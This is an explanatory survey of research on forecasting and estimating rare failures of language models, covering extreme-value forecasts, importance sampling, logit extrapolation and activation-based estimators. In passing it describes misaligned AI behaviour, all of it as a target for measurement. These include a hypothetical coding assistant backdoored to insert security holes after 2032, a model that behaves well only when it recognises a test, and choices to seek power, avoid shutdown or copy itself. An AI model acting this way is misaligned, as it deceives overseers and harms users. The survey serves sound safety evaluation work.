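Jones and colleagues use m evaluation queries to forecast what will happen with n deployment queries from the same population, where n is much larger than m. They first find the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are far larger. The worst query among 100,000 will probably be worse than the worst among 1,000, and they aim to predict by how much. They call the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries the worst-query risk.

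The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions, whatever the distribution of the individual values. One of these is the Gumbel family. In its tail, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls linearly as the level rises.

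Probabilities can't follow such a line indefinitely because they can't exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and one half has a score of 0.37.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For high scores, the assumption is that

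log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where the slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by least squares from the ten highest evaluation scores. With 1,000 evaluation queries, they pair the highest score with a share of 1/1,000, the next with 2/1,000, and so on down to 10/1,000.

Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Its share is 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, which rearranges to

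Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this last step with a minus sign in front of b, but that sign does not follow from the line above it. The formula p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))) turns the forecast score back into a probability. Together, the two formulas imply that −log p is proportional to n^(1/a). Because a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in n.

Suppose that one evaluation query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent's magnitude falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces the remaining magnitude by a third.

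| Share of queries at or above this level | Elicitation probability | Exponent | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.000001 | 6 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001 | 4 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.0022 | 2.67 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 | 1.78 | −1.41 |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | 0.065 | 1.19 | −1.00 |

A tester who drew one answer to each of the 1,000 evaluation queries would almost certainly see no failure. Yet the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce a failure about once in 60 tries, a probability of 0.017. With the misprinted sign, the same numbers would give a probability of 0.996.

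Jones and colleagues give a reason to expect this pattern. When developers train language models, the logarithm of the model's average loss falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing power rises. Like training, searching through n queries for the one most likely to cause a failure is a kind of optimisation, so its results might improve with similar regularity, but experiments are needed to test this.

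### Results on models from 2024

The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku in a smaller test. These models are all from 2024, so the results don't show how well the method would work on current models.

The main experiment used hazardous facts about ten chemicals and nine biological agents. For each fact, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract it. Jones and colleagues discarded queries that already contained the key term, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. In most tests, they measured the probability that the model being tested would answer with one fixed sentence stating the fact.

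They then divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For each deployment set, they forecast the worst-query risk and compared the forecast with the actual highest probability. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −log p is log-normal. This baseline depends mostly on ordinary queries, whereas the straight-line forecast depends only on the ten riskiest.

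The straight-line forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, and the log-normal forecasts missed by 2.4, a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the straight-line forecasts came within one order of magnitude of the true value. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method gives no margin of error, so a developer can't tell beforehand whether her forecast is close or far off.

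Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, since it could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. For deployments of 10,000 queries, raising the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the straight-line method's average error from 2.15 to 1.29 orders of magnitude, while the baseline's error barely changed.

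The gap between the methods was wider for behavior frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. The log-normal method made moderate errors in estimating extreme scores, which led to very large errors in estimating how many queries exceed the threshold.

| What the researchers forecast | Straight line: average error in orders of magnitude | Log-normal baseline: average error |
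|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, hazardous facts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, hazardous facts, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, hazardous facts, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The last row comes from an experiment with no attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for fields such as sales and medicine. System prompts are the standing instructions a company gives a model for use in its product. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues tried to predict how many system prompts would make the model prefer such an option, using evaluation sets in which no prompt did. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it acts more freely.

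To cover other wordings of the same fact, the researchers sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 test queries, or 500 answers for the facts that appeared least often, and counted the answers that contained the key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but a low error was easier to achieve in this test because a rate measured from 100 answers is either zero or at least 1%, so the values to be forecast covered a much narrower range. The test also took about a million samples for each fact, so ways to measure elicitation probabilities with less compute would be useful.

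Testers can also use the forecasts to decide how to allocate computing power. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether the worst query would come from generating many attack queries with a model that takes less compute to run or fewer with one that takes more. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

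None of these tests reached the scale of a popular product. Going from 1,000 evaluation queries to a billion deployment queries means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, and Jones and colleagues checked at most three. They argue that going further needs only slightly more extrapolation on the same plot. Such a forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight and future users send the same kinds of queries as those in the evaluation set. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers would violate the second condition.

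### Why the forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analysed the errors of this method mathematically. They define the error as the forecast score minus the highest score that actually occurs in deployment, so a positive error is an over-prediction. They then split it into parts:

forecast error = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

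The rank term would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight, because the highest scores in a sample depend partly on chance. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, is rarely the exact value that one query in 1,000 exceeds. This random variation makes the least-squares line too shallow. The forecast divides by the slope, so it overstates how quickly the risk grows with n.

For a fit to ten points, the constants that Schwarzer and Niekum calculated imply that forecast scores rise about 32% too fast on average. If the line in the worked example were exactly right, the average forecast score for one query in 100,000 would correspond to a probability of about 0.06 instead of the true 0.017. The bias increases with the distance extrapolated. Simulations with a million trials at each of five distances closely matched the calculated values.

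This is why the method usually over-predicts, which is safer than under-predicting. Only about a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low, which fits this explanation.

The curvature term appears when the tail is not straight. It makes the forecast too high if very high scores become scarce faster than the line implies, and too low if they become scarce more slowly. In the second case, it can cancel some of the rank term. Belonging to the Gumbel family does not guarantee a straight tail at practical sample sizes. For example, the maximum of many draws from a bell curve tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the bell curve's own tail keeps bending downwards.

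The occupancy term matters most for rare extreme failures. Suppose a small fraction ε of queries belongs to a separate, much riskier group. The chance that the evaluation set contains none of them while the deployment set contains at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

If one query in 10,000 belongs to a risky group, a set of 1,000 evaluation queries has about a 90% chance of containing none from that group, while 100,000 deployment queries would contain about ten. When the evaluation set misses the group, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. Those scores can form a perfectly straight line, yet a forecast extended from that line can be far too low.

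The coding assistant that inserts security holes from 2032 onwards would produce this error. If no evaluation job contains such a date, the riskiest jobs in the set are the ones where the assistant is most likely to make an ordinary mistake, and extrapolating from them predicts only worse ordinary mistakes. A standard correction to the forecasts can't fix this, because two models with identical scores on ordinary queries may differ completely on the queries missing from the set.

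Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, extrapolating from 5,000 to 50,000. They used several scores, including the length of the assistant's answer, its toxicity according to a classifier, and the probability that a small model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too high on average for these scores, but too low for one that measured how improbable a whole answer was. Some scores appear to have a ceiling, and the fitted line continues past it while the deployment maximum only approaches it. These scores are only loosely related to severe failures, but they show that tails differ greatly between measures.

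### Training models to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecasting method works better on it. The forecast error depends smoothly on the model's weights, so they can use it as a training objective. At each training step, they randomly divide a pool of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, make a forecast, and adjust the weights to reduce the error.

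Without safeguards, this procedure can make a model's failures easier to predict by making them more likely. In one illustration, the forecast for the prompt most likely to make the model reveal a secret password was equivalent to a probability of 35% before training, while the actual probability was 93%. After training, both were about 98%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block adjustments that would raise the risk on any prompt. They also penalise drift from the model's original behaviour or its main task.

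In their language-model experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, a password and told it to keep it secret. Most test prompts were moderately difficult attempts to get the password, but about 0.3% were much stronger attacks that they had optimised by computer. An evaluation set of 44 prompts therefore usually contained no strong attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained about three.

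For passwords held out of training, the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt fell by a factor of about 60. Roughly, forecasts that had been off by a factor of 60 were now off by a factor of two. Ordinary training against leaks made the password equally hard to extract, but it improved the forecasts less than 20-fold and changed the model's behaviour on unrelated conversations more than 100 times as much.

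The second experiment used a simulated agent that had to cross an eight-by-eight grid to a goal while avoiding traps. About 1.5 layouts in 1,000 were full of traps, and the rest had none. The new training method reduced the agent's worst-case loss relative to the best possible route by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training. It reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training's 15. The new method improved the forecasts more than ordinary training only when a simple correction was also applied to them, which raised the factors to 52 and 26 respectively.

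The benefit may shrink in larger models. When Schwarzer and Niekum repeated the password experiment with Qwen3-8B, the squared error fell by a factor of only 1.4, or 1.65 with the correction. They ran just three repetitions, and the original forecasts for this model were already more accurate, which left less room for improvement.

In both experiments, the researchers had put the rare, risky cases into the training pool themselves. The training reduces the occupancy term only for types of failure that the developer already has examples of. If a developer had never thought of failures triggered by a date, the training would bring the same ordinary mistakes closer to a straight line without revealing that a type was missing.

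### Importance sampling

A forecast over many queries needs a reliable elicitation probability for each query, but measuring rare failures by plain sampling takes a very large number of samples. Importance sampling needs fewer because it samples from a distribution in which the failure is common, then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution. Angell and colleagues do this with a steered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often.

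Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the complete answer x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version gives it. A judge sets h(x) to 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After drawing k answers from the unsafe version, the estimate of the original model's failure rate is

(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the k answers

Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of these answers is 100,000 times less likely in the original model. Among 1,000 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful, and each counts as 0.00001 of a failure. The total is 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives a failure rate of one in a million for the original model. With plain sampling from the original model, it would take about a million answers to see one failure.

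The estimate is right on average if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But it can vary widely between runs, because the ratio p(x)/q(x) differs between answers and a few large ratios can dominate the sum. Steering the model harder produces harmful answers more often, but they become less like the ones the original model would give, so the ratios vary more.

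Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the versions close. They can blend the unsafe version's probabilities with the original's at each token. They can also have the unsafe version write only the beginning of an answer and the original model write the rest, so that the probabilities for the rest are identical and cancel out of the ratio. To set the steering strength, the blend and the switching point, they try random combinations on a tenth of the queries and pick the one that comes closest to the ideal of drawing only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model produces them.

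Researchers tested the method in April 2026 on five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. With 1,000 samples per query, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also tested innocent queries, using 20 questions that might lead a model to flatter the user and 20 that might lead it to invent facts. On these, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size they tried.

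Nobody has directly checked the estimates at much lower probabilities. Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a five in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to one question, and a comparison set of 10,000 samples is too small to confirm or refute that. But the researchers could confirm that differences between phrasings were real. They tried each of 100 requests 100 times on Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% when the researchers used the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk.

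They also used the estimates to predict risk on new queries. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They took 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests, used a random 30% for evaluation, and accurately predicted the worst cases among the rest. This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because with 25 paraphrases of each request, nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. The formula also can't predict cases more extreme than those in the evaluation set, since it gives zero risk for any threshold above the highest evaluation score. But the accurate estimates for single queries could replace the fixed sentences in Jones and colleagues' method, as Angell and colleagues suggest.

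A more basic difficulty, which Schwarzer and Niekum point out, is that the unsafe version must cover every kind of failure, and building one that does usually requires already knowing what the method is supposed to reveal. If steering makes a model more willing to explain how to hurt someone but no more likely to write subtle security holes, most estimates of the rate of security holes will be too low, because a small sample will seldom contain the rare answer whose large ratio would correct them. The tester will not be able to see this error in the results.

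The method also needs the model's weights, which developers have but most outsiders don't. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. They describe how to extend it to reasoning models and conversations, but testing conversations would also require a realistic simulation of what users say next.

### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

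Importance sampling uses the unsafe version and the original, but not the models one could construct between them. Pernice and Aranguri's method, Logit Path Extrapolation, uses these intermediate models. They tested it in 2026 using Qwen 3 4B and a variant modified to rarely refuse harmful requests.

At each token, Pernice and Aranguri compute the logits of the original model and a less safe variant, blend them, and sample the next token from the result. The original model's weight in the blend is α, so α = 0 gives the less safe variant and α = 1 gives the original. They found that, for a given harmful prompt, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as α increases, once the rate is below about 50%. They therefore measure the rate at values of α where compliance is common enough to count, then extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

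For example, suppose the blended model complies in 10% of rollouts at α = 0.6 and in 1% at α = 0.7. Extrapolating that tenfold drop per step of 0.1 gives a forecast of one in 100,000 at α = 1. A tester can measure the first two rates with a few hundred rollouts in total, but would need about 100,000 rollouts of the original model to expect one failure.

To find a good starting point, Pernice and Aranguri first try α = 0.95 and move towards the less safe variant in steps of 0.05, with ten rollouts at each step, until at least half of the rollouts comply. They then work back towards the original with up to 100 rollouts per step, and stop when none comply. They fit the line to the rates from this second pass.

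The evaluation used standard harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, keeping only those that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 rollouts. Some of these prompts produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 rollouts, and others produced none. The method had to tell the two groups apart. Pernice and Aranguri measured its success by the chance that a random prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than a random prompt from the second. On this measure, the method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts and also beat importance sampling.

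The result shows that the method ranks prompts well, but not that its estimated rates are accurate. If every estimate were ten times too high, the ranking and the score would be unchanged. A tester looking for the most dangerous prompts needs only the ranking, but a developer who wants to know whether to expect 10 failures a day or 100 needs accurate rates. Pernice and Aranguri show examples in which the line ends near the true rate, but the 30-fold figure doesn't measure how close the estimates are.

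Importance sampling might have done better in the comparison if the less safe variant had been tuned first. Pernice and Aranguri drew their samples directly from that variant, whereas Angell and colleagues obtained their savings after adjusting the steering strength and bringing their unsafe variant closer to the original model.

Pernice and Aranguri state two limits of their method. It requires another model in which the behaviour is more common, and the straight-line relationship is an observation that may not hold in other settings. For harmful requests, developers usually have a suitable variant, such as a copy of the model from before safety training. It is less clear where they would find a variant of a coding agent that deletes files more often but otherwise behaves the same. If a behaviour switched on suddenly near one end of the path, the measured points would not show it.

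A related technique, logit diff amplification, also combines the logits of two models, but it extrapolates beyond one of them instead of blending the two, and it is meant to find examples of rare behaviours. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their own method to whole testing procedures, such as an automated attacker that talks to the model over several turns, since the method only needs a test that each run either passes or fails. They haven't yet reported results for this.

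### A rate for a behaviour that someone has named

All of these methods require developers to define the failure before they measure it. Jones and colleagues need a target sentence, a key term or a misaligned option; Angell and colleagues need a judge and a steering direction; and Pernice and Aranguri need a pass-or-fail test and a suitable variant. A developer who has these can learn before release that a specified behaviour will probably occur, even if it never occurred in ordinary tests. The developer can then delay the release, add a filter or test the riskiest queries more thoroughly.

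Importance sampling also collects examples of harmful answers that the original model could have given. But none of the methods identifies a mechanism, since even a steering direction that reliably produces harmful answers may not be what causes the original model's rare ones.

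## Estimating tiny probabilities from a model's internals

Importance sampling and logit extrapolation both need a less safe version of the model. Another way to estimate the rate of a rare failure is to study how one model's activations vary across ordinary inputs and work out how often they would reach a state that produces the failure. In principle, this could give the rate without a single example of the failure. So far, researchers have published results only for very small networks and very simple "failures".

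### A rare token as a test case

In October 2024, Wu and Hilton used a rare token as a stand-in for a dangerous behaviour. For an input x drawn from a known distribution and a model M running at temperature zero, the task is to estimate

P(M(x) = t)

for a target token t, using too few runs to expect t to appear even once.

The eight input distributions included strings of hexadecimal digits, jumbled pieces of Python code and English words in random order. The researchers drew each token in an input independently. Most inputs were therefore nonsense, but the researchers could easily calculate the exact probability of each one, which importance sampling requires.

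Wu and Hilton used three transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. At each position, these models compute a list of 512 activations and output one of 48,262 possible tokens. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method roughly 65,000 model runs.

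### Searching for inputs that produce the token

The most direct estimators look for inputs that produce the target token, then correct for having looked. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling uses gradients, which approximate how much the target's logit would rise if a particular token stood at a particular position. Let p_i(x) be the ordinary probability of token x at position i, and s_i(x) its average gradient score. The method draws tokens from a new distribution,

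q_i(x) ∝ p_i(x) × exp(s_i(x)/T)

where T controls how strongly the scores shift the probabilities. After each batch of inputs, it recalculates the scores and shifts the distribution again. An input that produces the target counts for p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, as in the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues.

This gradient search scores each position separately, so it can miss a token that the model outputs only when, say, the last two tokens of the input match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling instead takes a random walk through complete inputs. At each step, it uses gradients to propose a change to one token, then accepts or rejects the change at random. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit each input in proportion to its ordinary probability multiplied by exp(target logit/T).

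Both methods depend on the search. If it finds no input that produces the token, the estimate is zero.

### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition doesn't need a triggering input. Wu and Hilton run the model on n ordinary inputs and, for each one, record the 512 activations that the model then converts into logits. They whiten these activations, which means rescaling and rotating them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They then choose one direction in this space and split each set of activations into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.

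If a and b are independent, the a from one input could just as well have occurred with the b from another. Combining every a with every b therefore turns n real sets of activations into n² candidates. The estimate is the share of candidates for which the target token would have the highest logit. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion candidates, which is also the number of runs Wu and Hilton needed to find the true probabilities. For each b, a program can calculate the range of a that would produce the target and count how many recorded values of a fall within it, so it doesn't have to check every candidate.

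How much recombination helps depends on how evenly a and b contribute to the output. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent quantities that follow bell curves. If the token depends only on a, recombination doesn't help, and a one-in-a-billion event still takes about a billion runs. If the token depends equally on a and b, the number of runs falls to about 1/√p, or 32,000. If b matters twice as much as a, the number is about 100,000. Since a contains only one dimension and b contains 511, a's direction has to be unusually important for the two to contribute equally. Wu and Hilton choose the direction that leads from the average state to the nearest state in which the model outputs the target token.

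The method's weak point is its assumption that a and b are independent. Whitening makes them uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose some inputs make a extreme, in either direction, while b stays near its average, and other inputs make b extreme while a stays near its average. The correlation is zero, yet a and b are never extreme together. Recombination would pair an extreme a with an extreme b and count states the model never reaches.

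Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores zero, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
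| Bell curve fitted to the gap between logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gradient search | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better than recombination at every size, and the random walk was best in the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. Still, none of the methods was precise. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if it overestimated every probability about elevenfold. Giving Quadratic Logit Decomposition many more runs improved it only up to a point, which suggests that its false assumption of independence limited its accuracy.

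Wu and Hilton still think activation-based methods are worth developing, partly because a developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of a dangerous output. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. An estimate based on activations could guide training even when nobody can find a bad input.

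### Reaching a rare event in steps

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces recombination with multilevel splitting, a technique from physics for simulating rare events. It divides one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely steps. If one state in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a higher one, and so on through six thresholds, the probability of passing all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 states at each step, about 100 would pass each time, which is enough to estimate the share well. This uses 6,000 states in total, whereas the event would have only about a 0.6% chance of appearing in 6,000 plain samples.

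Parulekar and Liu apply this to the activations near the end of the model. They score each state by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model outputs the target once the score reaches zero. Their method starts with 2,000 states from ordinary inputs and sets the threshold so that about 40% pass. It discards the rest and copies those that pass until there are 2,000 again. At this rate, it takes about 15 steps to reach a one-in-a-million event and 23 to reach one in a billion.

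The method must then vary the copies, because otherwise no state could score higher than the best of the original 2,000. At each level it tries 900 small random changes to each state and rejects any that would drop the state's score below the threshold. It also accepts or rejects changes according to how plausible the new state is under a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the activations from ordinary inputs.

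The estimate can only be as accurate as this fitted distribution. The distribution treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent, so the new method still has the problem with recombination, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge. But it lets them choose how common extreme values should be. They tested different choices for 12 tokens on hexadecimal strings with the two-layer model. When they used a bell curve, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. That share fell to 8% with their standard choice, a curve with heavier tails, and to zero with even heavier tails.

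The method may also reach a state that no text could put the model in, even though the model could produce the target token from that state. Quadratic Logit Decomposition has the same limitation. An input search does not, because every hit is a real input that a tester can run again.

### When underestimates cost more

The input searches often gave estimates of zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer would have no true probabilities to fit such a curve to, since finding them is the purpose of the exercise. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

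∫ from p to q of (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

where ε is a tiny constant. They multiply the result by p^(α − 2), so that an estimate wrong by a given factor costs about the same however rare the event is. The exponent α sets the relative cost of underestimates. At 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. At 2, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss except for ε.

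They repeated Wu and Hilton's test without the fitted adjustment. The losses below are averages over the eight distributions. The scales for the two values of α differ, so losses can only be compared within a row.

| Penalty | Model | Gradient search | Random walk | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (α = 1.5) | 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
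| Equal (α = 1.5) | 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| Equal (α = 1.5) | 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | 1 layer | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | 2 layers | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | 4 layers | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The input searches, which performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, now perform worst. Much of their earlier success must have come from the adjustment, which replaced zeros with sensible small numbers. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its results somewhat.

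Multilevel splitting is best or nearly tied when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. The two methods nearly tie in the two-layer model because splitting did much worse than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on hexadecimal strings but better on most of the other distributions. Splitting's estimates centre on the true values but scatter widely, and some are far too low. Quadratic Logit Decomposition usually overestimates, particularly for the rarest tokens. At α = 2, an estimate a thousand times too low is penalized about 170 times as heavily as one a thousand times too high, so a few bad underestimates outweigh many overestimates, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition does better than splitting.

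The best method therefore depends on what the estimate is for. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic risks would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real danger. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6 for this purpose, and an α of 3 already penalizes a tenfold underestimate about 100 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. But a method that overestimates most for the rarest events would make a very safe model look less safe than it is. Averaging repeated runs of the splitting method wouldn't remove its large underestimates, because repeated runs for the same token gave nearly the same answer.

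The advantage of splitting is less certain than the averages suggest. A one-in-a-billion token appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, so the reference value for its probability has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the least reliable reference values, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination at α = 1.5.

Splitting is also slow, with each estimate taking 300 to 400 times as long as one from Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Parulekar and Liu's operation counts for the two-layer model imply that one estimate required as much arithmetic as nearly 8 million ordinary runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would produce a one-in-a-million token about eight times, and the same runs could be used to estimate the probability of every other token. Splitting becomes worthwhile for events around one in ten million or rarer.

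Parulekar and Liu suggest using their estimates in the deployment forecasts of Jones and colleagues. This would take some adaptation, because those forecasts need the elicitation probability of a fixed query, whereas splitting, like Wu and Hilton's methods, estimates how often a random input leads to a particular token at temperature zero.

### Following a distribution through the network

Wu and Hilton's work is part of a larger programme at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. The Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that must never make catastrophic suggestions, such as building a doomsday device. A second network, the catastrophe detector, reads each suggestion and outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The assistant and the detector together form one large network, and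 the problem is to estimate how often it outputs 1.

The proposed method follows the distribution of inputs through the network instead of running individual inputs. The simplest version describes the activations at each layer with a multidimensional bell curve. The researcher starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs, calculates what the first layer does to them, fits a new bell curve to the result, and repeats this for each layer. The final distribution gives a probability of catastrophe even if nobody has found a catastrophic input.

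The essay gives an example of how small such an estimate can be. The detector flags an action only when it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once, and the researcher finds a feature responsible for each, active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. But if a single kind of request activates all 20 together, the probability could be as high as one in 100.

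The Center argues that rough estimates can still be useful. It is most worried about a model that behaves well in tests but causes harm when it recognises real use. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, perhaps too rarely for testers to see. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model would take one by accident far less often than that. The estimates could therefore distinguish the two models even if they were wrong by a large factor.

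The essay also explains why following activations layer by layer can't be the final method. Suppose the first layer computes h(x), a complicated yes-or-no function of the input that returns "yes" half the time. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. A method that doesn't keep track of how the first answer was computed will treat the two answers as independent coin flips and estimate one half. This kind of error occurs whenever different layers process the same information.

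A set of features, as in a sparse autoencoder, could replace the bell curve. The Center describes a version whose training objective a computer could calculate for a whole distribution, so training wouldn't depend on having sampled a catastrophic input. But the objective would still reward features that describe typical behaviour. A "lethality" feature might be very informative about the risk of catastrophe but tell us almost nothing about ordinary requests, and the Center's essay leaves open how to define an objective that would favour such a feature.

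### Explanations that fall short of proof

A proof that a network never behaves catastrophically would have to rule out every exception. This is probably infeasible for large networks, because accurately computing the probability of catastrophic behavior is at least as hard as a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The Center hopes instead to use heuristic explanations, which treat two things as independent unless someone has pointed out a connection between them. These explanations give a best guess that further observations can change.

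One of the essay's examples is a logical formula with three conditions on five true-or-false variables. Each condition holds for 7/8 of all settings of the variables. If we presume that the conditions are independent, we can estimate that the formula holds for (7/8)³ of the settings, or about 67%. In fact, any two of the conditions need opposite values of some variable to fail, so they can never fail together. The chances of failure add up to 3/8, and the formula holds for exactly 62.5% of the settings. The first estimate was close and took almost no work, though it wasn't a proof.

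A heuristic explanation can leave out an important connection, so the Center needs a way to judge how complete one is. It has proposed surprise accounting, which adds the number of bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once we accept it. A better explanation has a lower total. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly guessing a fair coin flip counts for one bit.

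Suppose the network that compares h(x) with itself outputs 1 on all of 1,024 inputs. If we treat each output as a coin flip, the outputs contain 1,024 bits of surprise. Now suppose it takes 50 bits to explain that both layers compute the same function. The outputs are then no longer surprising, so the total of explanation length and remaining surprise is 50 bits. Listing every output would also remove the surprise, but the list would take 1,024 bits, so the total would not fall. A low total shows that the explanation describes a real regularity.

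The accounting has the same weakness as the feature-learning objective when failures are rare. A mechanism that affects one use in a million hardly changes how surprising a clean test record is, so an explanation can omit it and still score very well. To get an explanation that includes the mechanism, researchers would need to apply the accounting to inputs where it matters, such as files dated after 2032 for the coding assistant.

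### Beating sampling on random networks

In 2025 the Center adopted the more concrete goal of matching random sampling within the same computing time. Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* gives an example of how understanding a model's internals could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Finding one catastrophic output by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs. A researcher who knows the conditions can measure each one separately with around a million runs and multiply the results.

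Neyman calls this kind of estimate mechanistic, as opposed to statistical. Suppose that everything we understand about a network implies that it outputs 1 half the time, but it outputs 1 on all of the first 100 inputs we try. A statistician would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. Someone making a mechanistic estimate would treat those 100 outputs as known and keep assuming that the network outputs 1 on half of the remaining inputs, until someone found a reason for the pattern. Neyman expects that a pattern too strong to be chance always has a reason that a short explanation can capture, which would make this approach less perverse than it seems.

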